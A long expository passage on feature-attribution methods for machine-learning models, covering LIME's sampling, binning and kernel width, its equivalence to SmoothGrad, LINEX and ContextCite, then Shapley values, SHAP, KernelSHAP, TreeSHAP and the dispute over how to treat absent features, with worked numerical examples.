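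A positive coefficient means that the feature's presence raises the output compared with its removal (deleting a word or greying out an image patch). The coefficient therefore measures the feature's contribution rather than a slope.

When "off" means zero, the example model has four on-off combinations: f(3, 1) = 6, f(3, 0) = 3, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(0, 0) = 0. Suppose all four are equally common in the sample, the surrogate includes a constant, and each missing feature multiplies a combination's weight by w. The surrogate's coefficients are then 3 + 3/(1 + w) for x1 and 3/(1 + w) for x2.

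| w | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all weights equal) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Close to 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The last row contains the occlusion effects from earlier, because only inputs with one feature missing still affect the fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives 0.25 as the default σ for images, which makes w about one ten-millionth. With unlimited samples and no penalty, LIME would therefore return almost exactly the occlusion effects.

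The sums show that LIME does not guarantee completeness. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that this makes LIME's explanations harder to check than SHAP's. The later method KernelSHAP uses nearly the same regression, but with weights that restore completeness. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel. For the example model, Integrated Gradients gave (4, 2), which is fairly close to the first row.

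The choice of simplified features also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone is in every patch, so no set of present and absent patches explains the label well.

### Tables and bins

A number in a table, such as an income, has no obvious "off" state. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the software creates each altered input by picking a random bin for every feature, then drawing a value inside that bin. The simplified feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. The altered input's weight depends only on how many features have changed bins.

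An explanation therefore concerns a range, such as "income between 35 and 52". For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with many samples the coefficient is

weight of the feature × (mean value in its own bin − average of the means in the other bins)

Suppose the four income bins in the loan example have means of 25, 45, 60 and 90 thousand dollars. The refused applicant earns 40 and falls in the second bin. The other three bin means average 58.3, and income has a weight of +2, so its LIME coefficient is 2 × (45 − 58.3) = −26.7. This is close to income's contribution of −30 relative to the average applicant, and it is negative even though the weight is positive.

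The bins can also make a feature disappear from the explanation. This can happen when the number of bins is odd and the feature's value is in the middle of its range, because the mean of its own bin then equals the average of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a linear model with ten features and evenly spread training data. Changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient in the explanation to nearly zero.

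Explanations can also jump at the edge of a bin. With x1 spread evenly from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 2, the input (3, 1) lies on the upper edge of a bin for both features. If all samples have equal weight and values are spread evenly within bins, the coefficients are (2.22, −2). At (3.01, 1.01), they are (1.33, 0.67). The model's output rises only from 6 to 6.05, but the coefficient for x2 changes sign. Inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. More bins make the jumps smaller, and users can turn binning off.

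### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most ten words in any review, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that the models used. The Parzen window method of Baehrens and colleagues recovered far fewer. A procedure that removed words one at a time did badly on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The test counted only which words appeared in the explanation, so it gives little evidence of whether their signs or sizes were right.

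Other experiments tested whether explanations help people find faults. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94.0 per cent accuracy on test messages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6 per cent on the test messages, but on a new collection of web pages about religion it scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the first.

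The researchers showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, and most chose the second classifier, although the first had higher test accuracy. In a follow-up, workers who knew nothing about machine learning chose words to delete from the faulty classifier's training data. Three rounds of deletions, averaging 3.6 minutes each, substantially improved its accuracy on the web pages.

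In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves on snow and huskies without snow, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. They then showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

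| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The fault was also ideal for LIME, since snow fills whole patches of an image. The study shows that highlighting the right region can expose a bad model, but it did not test whether the size of a coefficient means anything.

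### LIME without bins is SmoothGrad

With the bins turned off, LIME estimates slopes instead of contributions. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no distance weights or penalty. They proved that with unlimited samples this version gives the same result as SmoothGrad.

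Write each altered input as x + ε, where every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Because the noise in different features is uncorrelated, the least-squares slope for feature i is a covariance divided by a variance:

slope of xi = E[εi·f(x + ε)] / σ²

The bell curve p(ε) has a special property, p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²)·p(ε). Integration by parts can therefore replace the factor εi/σ² with a derivative of f, a result known as Stein's lemma:

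E[εi·f(x + ε)] / σ² = E[∂f/∂xi at x + ε]

The right-hand side is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. For the example model, the regression can be worked out directly. Expanding the output around (3, 1) gives

f(3 + ε1, 1 + ε2) = 6 − ε1 + 6·ε2 − ε1² + 3·ε2² + 2·ε1·ε2 + ε1·ε2²

After multiplication by ε1, only two terms have a non-zero average: −ε1², which averages −σ², and ε1²·ε2², which averages σ⁴. Dividing by σ² gives −1 + σ². The same steps for ε2 give 6, so the coefficients are

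LIME without bins = (−1 + σ², 6)

As σ shrinks to zero, the fitted coefficients approach the gradient, (−1, 6). A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so LIME recovers the model's weights for any σ. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that this also holds with LIME's usual distance weights and penalty, if binning is turned off and the sample is large.

Stein's lemma applies only when a function's slopes account for all of its changes, so the equivalence fails for random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. If a model jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, its gradient is zero on either side, so SmoothGrad gives zero. The practical advantage of fitting outputs instead of averaging gradients is that it captures the jump. A linear regression on noisy copies of x = 0 gives a slope of about 0.4 when σ is 1.

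But the regression needs more samples than SmoothGrad. In tests on neural networks that predict bankruptcies and online purchases, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two explanations nearly agreed after about 100 altered inputs, but SmoothGrad's stabilized with fewer. For the example model with σ = 0.8 and 50 samples, the regression gives x1 the wrong sign in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 14% for SmoothGrad. With 5,000 samples, LIME's default for tabular data, the regression is very unlikely to get the sign wrong.

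### The width of the neighbourhood

The neighbourhood's size can decide a sign. As with SmoothGrad, the sign for x1 follows −1 + σ², so it flips once σ exceeds 1. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of reversal in the default, binned version of LIME. When they explained a model fitted to wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as they widened the kernel.

The earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed that some widths can also make the coefficient of an important feature vanish. Its model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight more features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave x1 and x2 coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes were equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished. This version of LIME calculated distances from the raw values. With the default weights, which count changed bins, the width cannot make the coefficient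 of a feature in a linear model vanish, but the number of bins can.

Making the neighbourhood as small as possible does not solve the problem. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that LIME set every coefficient to zero when the kernel width was 0.1. The software's default is ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error. When features are uncorrelated, this shrinks each coefficient to

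slope × T / (T + λ)

where T is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean. A narrow kernel makes nearly all the weights tiny, so T is tiny too. If T is 0.01 and λ is 1, only about 1 per cent of the slope remains.

Users can check how well the surrogate fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested. With Gaussian noise, a linear surrogate explains about 90 per cent of the example model's variance when σ is 0.4 and 58 per cent when σ is 1. But a good fit doesn't guarantee that every sign is correct. Near (3, 1), x2 accounts for nearly all the variation, so a poor estimate for x1 hardly affects the overall fit. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no rule for choosing the width is widely accepted when the model's true structure is unknown. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice as a difficulty, especially with many features.

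One fix is to draw the altered inputs from near the explained input, because weights alone do not make a widely scattered sample local. Suppose the samples for the example model come from a Gaussian centred on the middle of the data, (2, 1), while the weights are centred on (3, 1), both with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a narrower one centred on (2.5, 1). The coefficients are then (0.5, 5), whereas a sample of the same narrower width centred on (3, 1) would give (−0.5, 6). *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that sampling across the whole dataset tended to hide local effects behind global ones. Its surrogate, which used only nearby samples, matched the model better around the explained input than LIME did, even when LIME used a narrower kernel.

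Another fix is to use a nonlinear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which samples inside a small ball around the input and fits a surrogate that can curve. It reports lower and less variable errors than LIME's across several classifiers and datasets. However, a curved surrogate can have several slopes for one feature, so the user must still decide how to turn them into one signed number.

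### Random samples

LIME draws new altered inputs every time, so two runs on the same prediction can disagree. *S-LIME* (2021) repeatedly applied LIME to one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data, and even the top three features entered the linear model in different orders. The Lasso adds to the problem because a small change in the sample can decide which of two similar features it keeps.

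Researchers measure this instability by running LIME repeatedly on the same input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices, one for whether the runs select the same features and one for whether those features receive similar coefficients. Both indices can be high for an explanation that is consistently wrong.

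The simplest way to make the explanations more consistent is to use a larger sample, but each altered input requires another run of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took less than 3 seconds to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 samples, but about 10 minutes to explain an image network's. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that reducing the number of queries is the most effective way to save time but makes the inconsistency worse.

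For images, even a large sample may not give a stable explanation. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph, with 16,384 samples each time. The Jaccard index between the two explanations, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, was below 0.4. The explanations differ because most samples get almost no weight. If a photograph has 20 patches, a typical sample greys out ten of them, and at the default width its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one sample in 50,000 has no more than one grey patch, so almost all the samples barely affect the fit.

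Tan and colleagues build LIME's weights into the sampling. Each patch stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), and all samples then count equally. With unlimited samples the result is the same as LIME's, but far fewer runs are wasted on inputs with almost no weight. The method still needs a sensible width σ. At the default of 0.25, the probability is so close to 1 that 16,384 samples would usually include no grey patches, leaving no variation to fit the surrogate to. Tan and colleagues also offer a version that adds Gaussian noise around the input, which removes the need for a replacement colour such as grey.

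Another approach replaces the random samples with real training examples near the input. This makes the results repeatable and the examples realistic, whereas LIME's usual sampling ignores correlations between features and can create impossible combinations. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be poor where there are few training examples. Researchers showed in 2020 that unrealistic samples also made LIME vulnerable to deliberate deception.

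### Dropping features with an unstable sign

If a feature's slope changes sign close to the input, the average slope may be a poor guide to action. One applicant could be told to raise the feature while another with almost identical details is told to lower it. In *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues proposed LINEX, a method that tends to remove such features from the explanation.

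LINEX creates several neighbourhoods around the input, for example by adding different amounts of noise. A feature's final coefficient is the sum of one part from each neighbourhood. The algorithm adjusts each part in turn to fit its own neighbourhood, holding the others fixed, and keeps it between −γ and +γ. If two neighbourhoods require opposite signs, one part ends up at −γ and the other at +γ, and they cancel. If the signs agree, the result is the smaller of the two slopes, provided γ is large enough.

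For the example model, the slope for x1 is −0.75 in the neighbourhood with σ = 0.5 and +3 in the one with σ = 2. The slope for x2 is 6 in both. LINEX would therefore give (0, 6), ignoring its additional penalty for using many features. A single regression on the combined samples would give about (2.8, 6), because the widely scattered samples have more influence on the fit.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also define unidirectionality, a score for how consistent the signs are. Each feature's score is the absolute difference between its numbers of positive and negative coefficients across m explanations, divided by m. The overall score is the average over all features. In the example, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1, for an average of 0.5.

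A zero from LINEX is useful to someone who wants advice on what to change, but it is easy to misread. LINEX gives zero both to features with no effect and to features with a large effect but no stable direction. In the example model, x1 alone accounts for a third of the variance over the ranges used for the Sobol indices.

### Surrogates for prompts

The on-off version of LIME is easy to apply to language models. A user often supplies documents along with a question, and may want to know which sentences led to a particular statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence as a feature. It deletes random sets of sentences and measures the probability the model then assigns to the original statement. It then uses the Lasso to fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds of that probability, and each sentence's coefficient is its score.

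Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all the altered prompts equal weight, and each sentence has a 50% chance of deletion. Occlusion misses cases where two sentences contain the same fact, but ContextCite's random deletions sometimes remove both sentences, so both can receive positive scores.

The method can need fewer runs than the document has sentences. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas deleting the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure, explains that a model often relies on only a few sentences when it writes a particular passage. The Lasso can then find those sentences from a small number of runs.

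Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention weights, similarity of meaning and single deletions. Using 64 to 256 runs could improve the results further. ContextCite also predicted the effect of random deletions well, but that test favours the method because its surrogate is trained on them.

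In another experiment, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. A sentence gets a high score if it led the model to make a statement, even if it doesn't support that statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence should still score highly, so a person checking the answer can find the source of the mistake.

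## From 2010: Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion credits the two features of the example model with 6 and 3, a total of 9 for an output of 6, because removing either feature also removes the term they share. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide such joint effects, in a paper about players who earn money together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". SHAP, the best-known explainer that uses this idea, treats a model's features as the players and the prediction as their earnings.

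### A game with two players

Suppose a baker working alone earns €300 a day. A driver working alone earns nothing, because there is no bread to deliver. Together they earn €600. Shapley's method divides this sum by treating the two as if they joined the business one at a time, and giving each the amount by which earnings rise when they join. The payments depend on who joins first, so the method averages them over both orders.

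| Order | Baker | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Baker joins first | 300 | 300 |
| Driver joins first | 600 | 0 |
| Average | 450 | 150 |

The example model has the same structure. With (0, 0) as the baseline, an absent feature takes the value zero. The output is then 0 with neither feature, f(3, 0) = 3 with x1 alone, f(0, 1) = 0 with x2 alone, and 6 with both. The Shapley contributions are therefore (4.5, 1.5).

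Integrated Gradients gave (4, 2) from the same baseline because it assigns two thirds of the shared term x1·x2² to x2, while Shapley's method splits that term equally.

For larger games, let v(S) be the amount that a set of players S, called a coalition, earns without the others. The function v is the value function. The Shapley value of player i among N players is

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(N − |S| − 1)! / N! ]·[ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

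where the sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i, if all orders are equally likely. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the two single players and 1/3 for joining both.

### Why this formula and no other

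Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, all of which closely resemble those for Integrated Gradients. Efficiency is the same property as completeness, and the dummy axiom again requires that a player who never adds anything receives nothing. Symmetry requires equal payments to two players who add the same amount to every coalition. Additivity, a form of linearity, requires that the payment for two games played together equal the sum of the payments for each.

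The proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, breaks every game into simple games in which a particular group earns a fixed sum only if all its members are present. Outsiders get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and members get equal shares, by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, each player's shares in the simple games add up to their share in the original game. The bakery game is the sum of one game that pays €300 whenever the baker is present and another that pays €300 only when both are. The baker gets €300 from the first and €150 from the second.

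The proof relies on additivity, which is not obviously a requirement of fairness. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young showed that a monotonicity condition can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom. Under this condition, if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's payment must be at least as large in the first game. This version later became the theory behind SHAP.

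### From games to predictions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, wanted to fix a flaw in explanation methods that change one feature at a time. Their example is the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer certain, so these methods assign no importance to either.

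Their remedy was to measure the effect of every subset of features. The value of a subset is the model's average output when those features keep their actual values and the others take all possible values, minus the average output when every feature varies. For the OR expression, the overall average is 3/4. Fixing either feature at 1, or both, raises the average to 1, so all three non-empty subsets have a value of 1/4. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1/4 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders. The contributions now add up to the difference between the output and its average.

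The same averaging corrects the opposite fault, occlusion's double counting of x1·x2².

In an earlier version of the method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had retrained the model for every subset. Averaging over hidden values avoids the retraining, but the number of subsets still doubles with each extra feature, to more than a billion for 30 features. They therefore estimated the contributions from random samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, describe the procedure for one feature, i:

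1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input w from the data.
2. Build an input that takes its values from x for i and every feature before it in the order, and from w for the rest.
3. Build a second input that is identical except that i takes its value from w.
4. Subtract the second output from the first, and average the differences over many draws.

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Some features need more draws than others because their effect varies more from one draw to the next. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that giving such features a larger share of the draws improved accuracy considerably. Replacing ordinary random numbers with one of Sobol's evenly spread sequences improved accuracy slightly further.

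One of their tests used a dataset in which two of the five features were copies of others. A neural network and a collection of decision trees predicted about equally well, but the explanations differed. The network relied on both the original features and their copies, while the trees relied on only one of each pair. The explanations showed what each model had learned, which could not be seen from the data alone.

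They also ran an experiment with 122 computer science students, who had to work out from seven examples how a model made its predictions and then predict its output for four new cases. In one task, the model predicted how often a cricket chirps from its length, the humidity and the temperature, but only temperature mattered. The students first did a task without explanations, then either the same task or another one with the contributions shown beside each example. In every group, their predictions were significantly better with the contributions.

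The students always saw the explanations second, so practice may account for part of the gain, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely for such short and simple tasks. The contributions also gave a strong hint in the cricket task, because they were zero for length and humidity in every example.

### Quantitative Input Influence

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, came to the Shapley value from a different problem, auditing automated decisions. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and changed one input at a time for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single change could alter the classification.

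Datta and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. For somebody young and poor, changing either age or income alone makes no difference, but changing both does. They therefore measured the influence of sets of inputs and used the Shapley value to divide it among the individual inputs. They compared the problem to measuring power in elections, where a state with fewer votes can matter more than a larger one if it often tips the result.

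Datta and colleagues doubted that additivity made sense for influence and preferred Young's monotonicity. Someone who is refused two loans can reasonably expect that if gender had a consistently larger effect on one refusal, the explanation of that refusal will give gender a larger number.

They also left open what to compare an input against. An auditor who wants to know why a model classified person A differently from person B can replace A's inputs with B's, instead of drawing replacements from the whole population. This is the same choice as the one between a single baseline and a background distribution.

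### What Lundberg and Lee proved

The name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had presented the approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. The 2017 paper starts by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right:

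g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z′1 + … + φN·z′N

Each z′i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method. They put six existing methods in this class: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, Quantitative Input Influence, and an older technique that retrains a linear regression on every subset of features.

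They then require three properties. Local accuracy is completeness, with φ0 as the reference output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a contribution of zero. Consistency is Young's condition restated for models. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every combination of other features as before, the feature's contribution must not fall. Their Theorem 1 states that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

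Consistency also implies that two models with the same outputs for every on-off combination must have the same feature contributions, however they behave between those points. For the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, x1·x2 and x1·x2² have the same outputs for all four combinations, so Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2) for both. Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for x1·x2 but (1/3, 2/3) for x1·x2², because it follows the output along the whole path from the baseline. Someone who thinks the path matters has a reason to reject consistency.

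The theorem also leaves the value function open. It shows how to divide the credit once v(S) exists for every S, but a model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so somebody must decide what the absent features do. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have their values in x ]

Because this is hard to compute, they offered two simplifications. If the features are independent, the absent ones can take values drawn from the data without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, the absent ones can simply take their average values. For the example model, with x1 spread evenly from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 2, the choice changes everything:

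| Absent features | Neither present | Only x1 present | Only x2 present | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 3 | 0 | (4.5, 1.5) |
| Set to their averages, 2 and 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | (0, 0) |
| Drawn from their ranges | 16/3 | 7 | 14/3 | (1.5, −5/6) |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same prediction and satisfy the theorem. The last row also satisfies Lundberg and Lee's definition exactly, because these features are independent.

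To test whether SHAP matched human intuition, Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the credit in two short stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the men. Lundberg and Lee found that the workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

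The evidence is thin. Only 30 people judged the symptoms and 52 the prize, and the published comparison used the most common answer to each story. Sharing out prize money is also the kind of problem Shapley devised the formula for. The study did not test whether SHAP helps people understand a model someone else built.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's most widely applicable algorithm, KernelSHAP, is LIME's on-off regression without the complexity penalty and with different weights. The weight of each combination follows a fixed formula instead of a kernel width that the user must choose:

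weight of S = (N − 1) / [ C(N, |S|)·|S|·(N − |S|) ]

Here C(N, |S|) is the number of coalitions with |S| members. With four features, the weights are:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The formula gives infinite weight to the coalitions with no features and with all of them, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at those two points, which guarantees completeness. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed, whereas KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one feature as much weight as a coalition missing one feature, because the Shapley value counts what a feature adds equally whether it joins first or last.

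For the example model with a zero baseline, exact agreement at the two end points requires φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 6. The two remaining combinations have equal weight, so the regression minimises

(3 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)²

Replacing φ2 with 6 − φ1 and minimising gives φ1 = 4.5 and φ2 = 1.5, the Shapley values. LIME with equal weights gave the same numbers earlier, but this agreement is specific to models with two features.

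With many features, KernelSHAP samples some coalitions and uses the regression to estimate the rest. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than the earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy, especially with a penalty that favours explanations with few features.

Later work improved the sampling. If KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, it rarely draws medium-sized ones. With 100 features, it draws coalitions of one feature about 25 times as often as coalitions of 50. In 2025, Christopher Musco and Teal Witter published Leverage SHAP, which draws every size equally often and adjusts the regression to compensate. They proved that the number of runs this needs for an accurate estimate grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

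### TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, sampling is unnecessary. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the features and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Consider an invented tree that predicts the probability that an applicant will repay a loan:

- If income is 50 thousand dollars or less, predict 0.2.
- If income is higher and the credit history is longer than five years, predict 0.9.
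- If income is higher and the credit history is shorter, predict 0.5.

An applicant earns 60 thousand and has a history of three years, so the prediction is 0.5. TreeSHAP follows the applicant's own branch when a feature is present, and when it is absent averages both branches, weighted by how many training examples went each way. If 60 per cent of the applicants in the training data had high incomes, and half of those had long histories, the prediction is 0.5 with neither feature present, 0.7 with income alone, 0.38 with history alone and 0.5 with both.

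The contributions are +0.16 for income and −0.16 for history. The prediction equals the average, but only because two effects cancel.

Doing this separately for every coalition would take too long for a large model. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree while keeping track of what share of all the coalitions would reach each branch. According to Sarpong and Commey, the computation grows in proportion to

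number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 230,000. Thirty features have more than a billion coalitions.

TreeSHAP also has a version that draws absent features from a reference dataset, ignoring the values of the present ones. If only 40 per cent of all applicants have long histories, income alone gives 0.66 instead of 0.7, because the 50 per cent in the tree applied only to people with high incomes. The contributions become +0.14 and −0.14. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (2022) describes this version as the one TreeSHAP implements, whereas Sarpong and Commey list both. A user who reports "TreeSHAP values" therefore needs to state which version produced them.

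### What the sign means

With the uniform background, the example model's Shapley values are 1.5 for x1 and −5/6 for x2, opposite in sign to the slopes, which are −1 and 6.

As with Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's effects, the number for x2 is negative because the output at x2 = 1 is below its average over x2, whether or not x1 is present. Learning that x2 is 1 should therefore lower one's estimate of the output, even though raising x2 would increase the output.

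The sign also depends on the background, as it did for the refused applicant's income. The contribution of x2 is +1.5 against the baseline (0, 0), but −5/6 against values drawn evenly from the two features' ranges.

To see the direction of an effect, a user can compare the contributions at several inputs. With x1 fixed at 3 and the uniform background, the Shapley value of x2 is

φ2 = 2.5·x2² − 10/3

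This is −3.33 when x2 is 0, −0.83 when it is 1 and 6.67 when it is 2. The contribution rises with x2, as the output does, and turns positive when x2 passes about 1.15. Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew plots of a feature's average contribution against its value. In one of their test datasets, values of one feature above 0.5 helped to make the class "1". The plot showed a negative contribution below that point and a positive one above it.

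Such a plot needs many explanations, and an average can hide interactions. Theorems published since 2022 limit what we can infer from a single SHAP sign about a model's behaviour near the input.

### The dispute over absent features

In most real data, features depend on each other, and Lundberg and Lee's definition no longer agrees with their shortcut. The two versions have separate names:

interventional: v(S) = average of f with S fixed and the other features drawn independently of S

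conditional: v(S) = average of f over cases in which the features in S have these values

Sarpong and Commey call the choice of value function often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. Each version has a characteristic failure.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the model x1 + x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal. At (1, 1), the interventional version gives each feature a value of 1/2. Calculating these values requires running the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Such inputs are called off-manifold because they are unlike anything in the real data, and training does not constrain the model's behaviour on them.

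They do no harm for this model, but they can if the model changes slightly. Adding the term 100·x1·(1 − x2) leaves the predictions for all real data unchanged, because the term is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it raises the output at (1, 0) to 101. The interventional contributions at (1, 1) then change from (0.5, 0.5) to (25.5, −24.5). These contributions are correct for the function as a whole, but they describe behaviour that no real case will trigger. The conditional version gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models.

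The conditional version can wrongly credit a feature that the model ignores. Let the model be x1, with x2 still an exact copy. At (1, 1), knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so the conditional contributions are (1/4, 1/4), even though the model never uses x2. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that, in general, this can happen when the ignored feature is correlated with one that the model uses, and that it never happens with interventional Shapley values.

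This matters in an audit for discrimination. Datta and colleagues imagine a removal company whose hiring system uses applicants' ability to lift heavy weights, which is correlated with gender. American law may allow the company to select for lifting ability on grounds of business necessity, but not for gender, so an auditor needs to know which of the two the system uses. The interventional version gives gender a value of zero if the system ignores it, while the conditional version may not.

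Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the interventional version with a causal argument. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguished between observing a value and setting it. Looking only at people who earn $40,000 also changes the likely values of their age, education and address, whereas typing 40,000 into a model's income field changes nothing else. They concluded that the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution, since the purpose is to find out what the model does with its inputs.

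SHAP's software drew absent features independently as an approximation to the conditional version in Lundberg and Lee's theory. Janzing and colleagues therefore considered the approximation better than the conditional version itself. They warned that attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately were a mistake.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also traces a practical weakness of conditional values to sparse data. If every applicant in a dataset has a different exact income, only the applicant being explained matches that income, so the average output for it is that applicant's own prediction. If the same is true of age and every other feature, all features get equal credit, even those the model ignores. Estimating the averages from similar applicants avoids this, but the explanation then depends on the definition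 of similarity.

Sundararajan and Najmi also study Baseline Shapley, which gives absent features the values of a single reference input, and prove a uniqueness result for it. Baseline Shapley doesn't require an estimate of how the features are distributed, but it still creates off-manifold inputs. For example, if the explained patient is a pregnant woman of 30 and the baseline is a man of 70, some of the inputs combine "male" with "pregnant".

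In 2020, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both versions have mathematical faults and that fixing them adds complications, such as the need for a causal model of the features. They also questioned whether people want an explanation to divide credit.

Two replies from 2022 try to avoid impossible inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) proposes cohort Shapley, which uses only observed cases. The value of a set of features is the model's average output over real cases that resemble the explained case on those features. However, an exact copy of an important feature still shares the credit, as in the conditional version.

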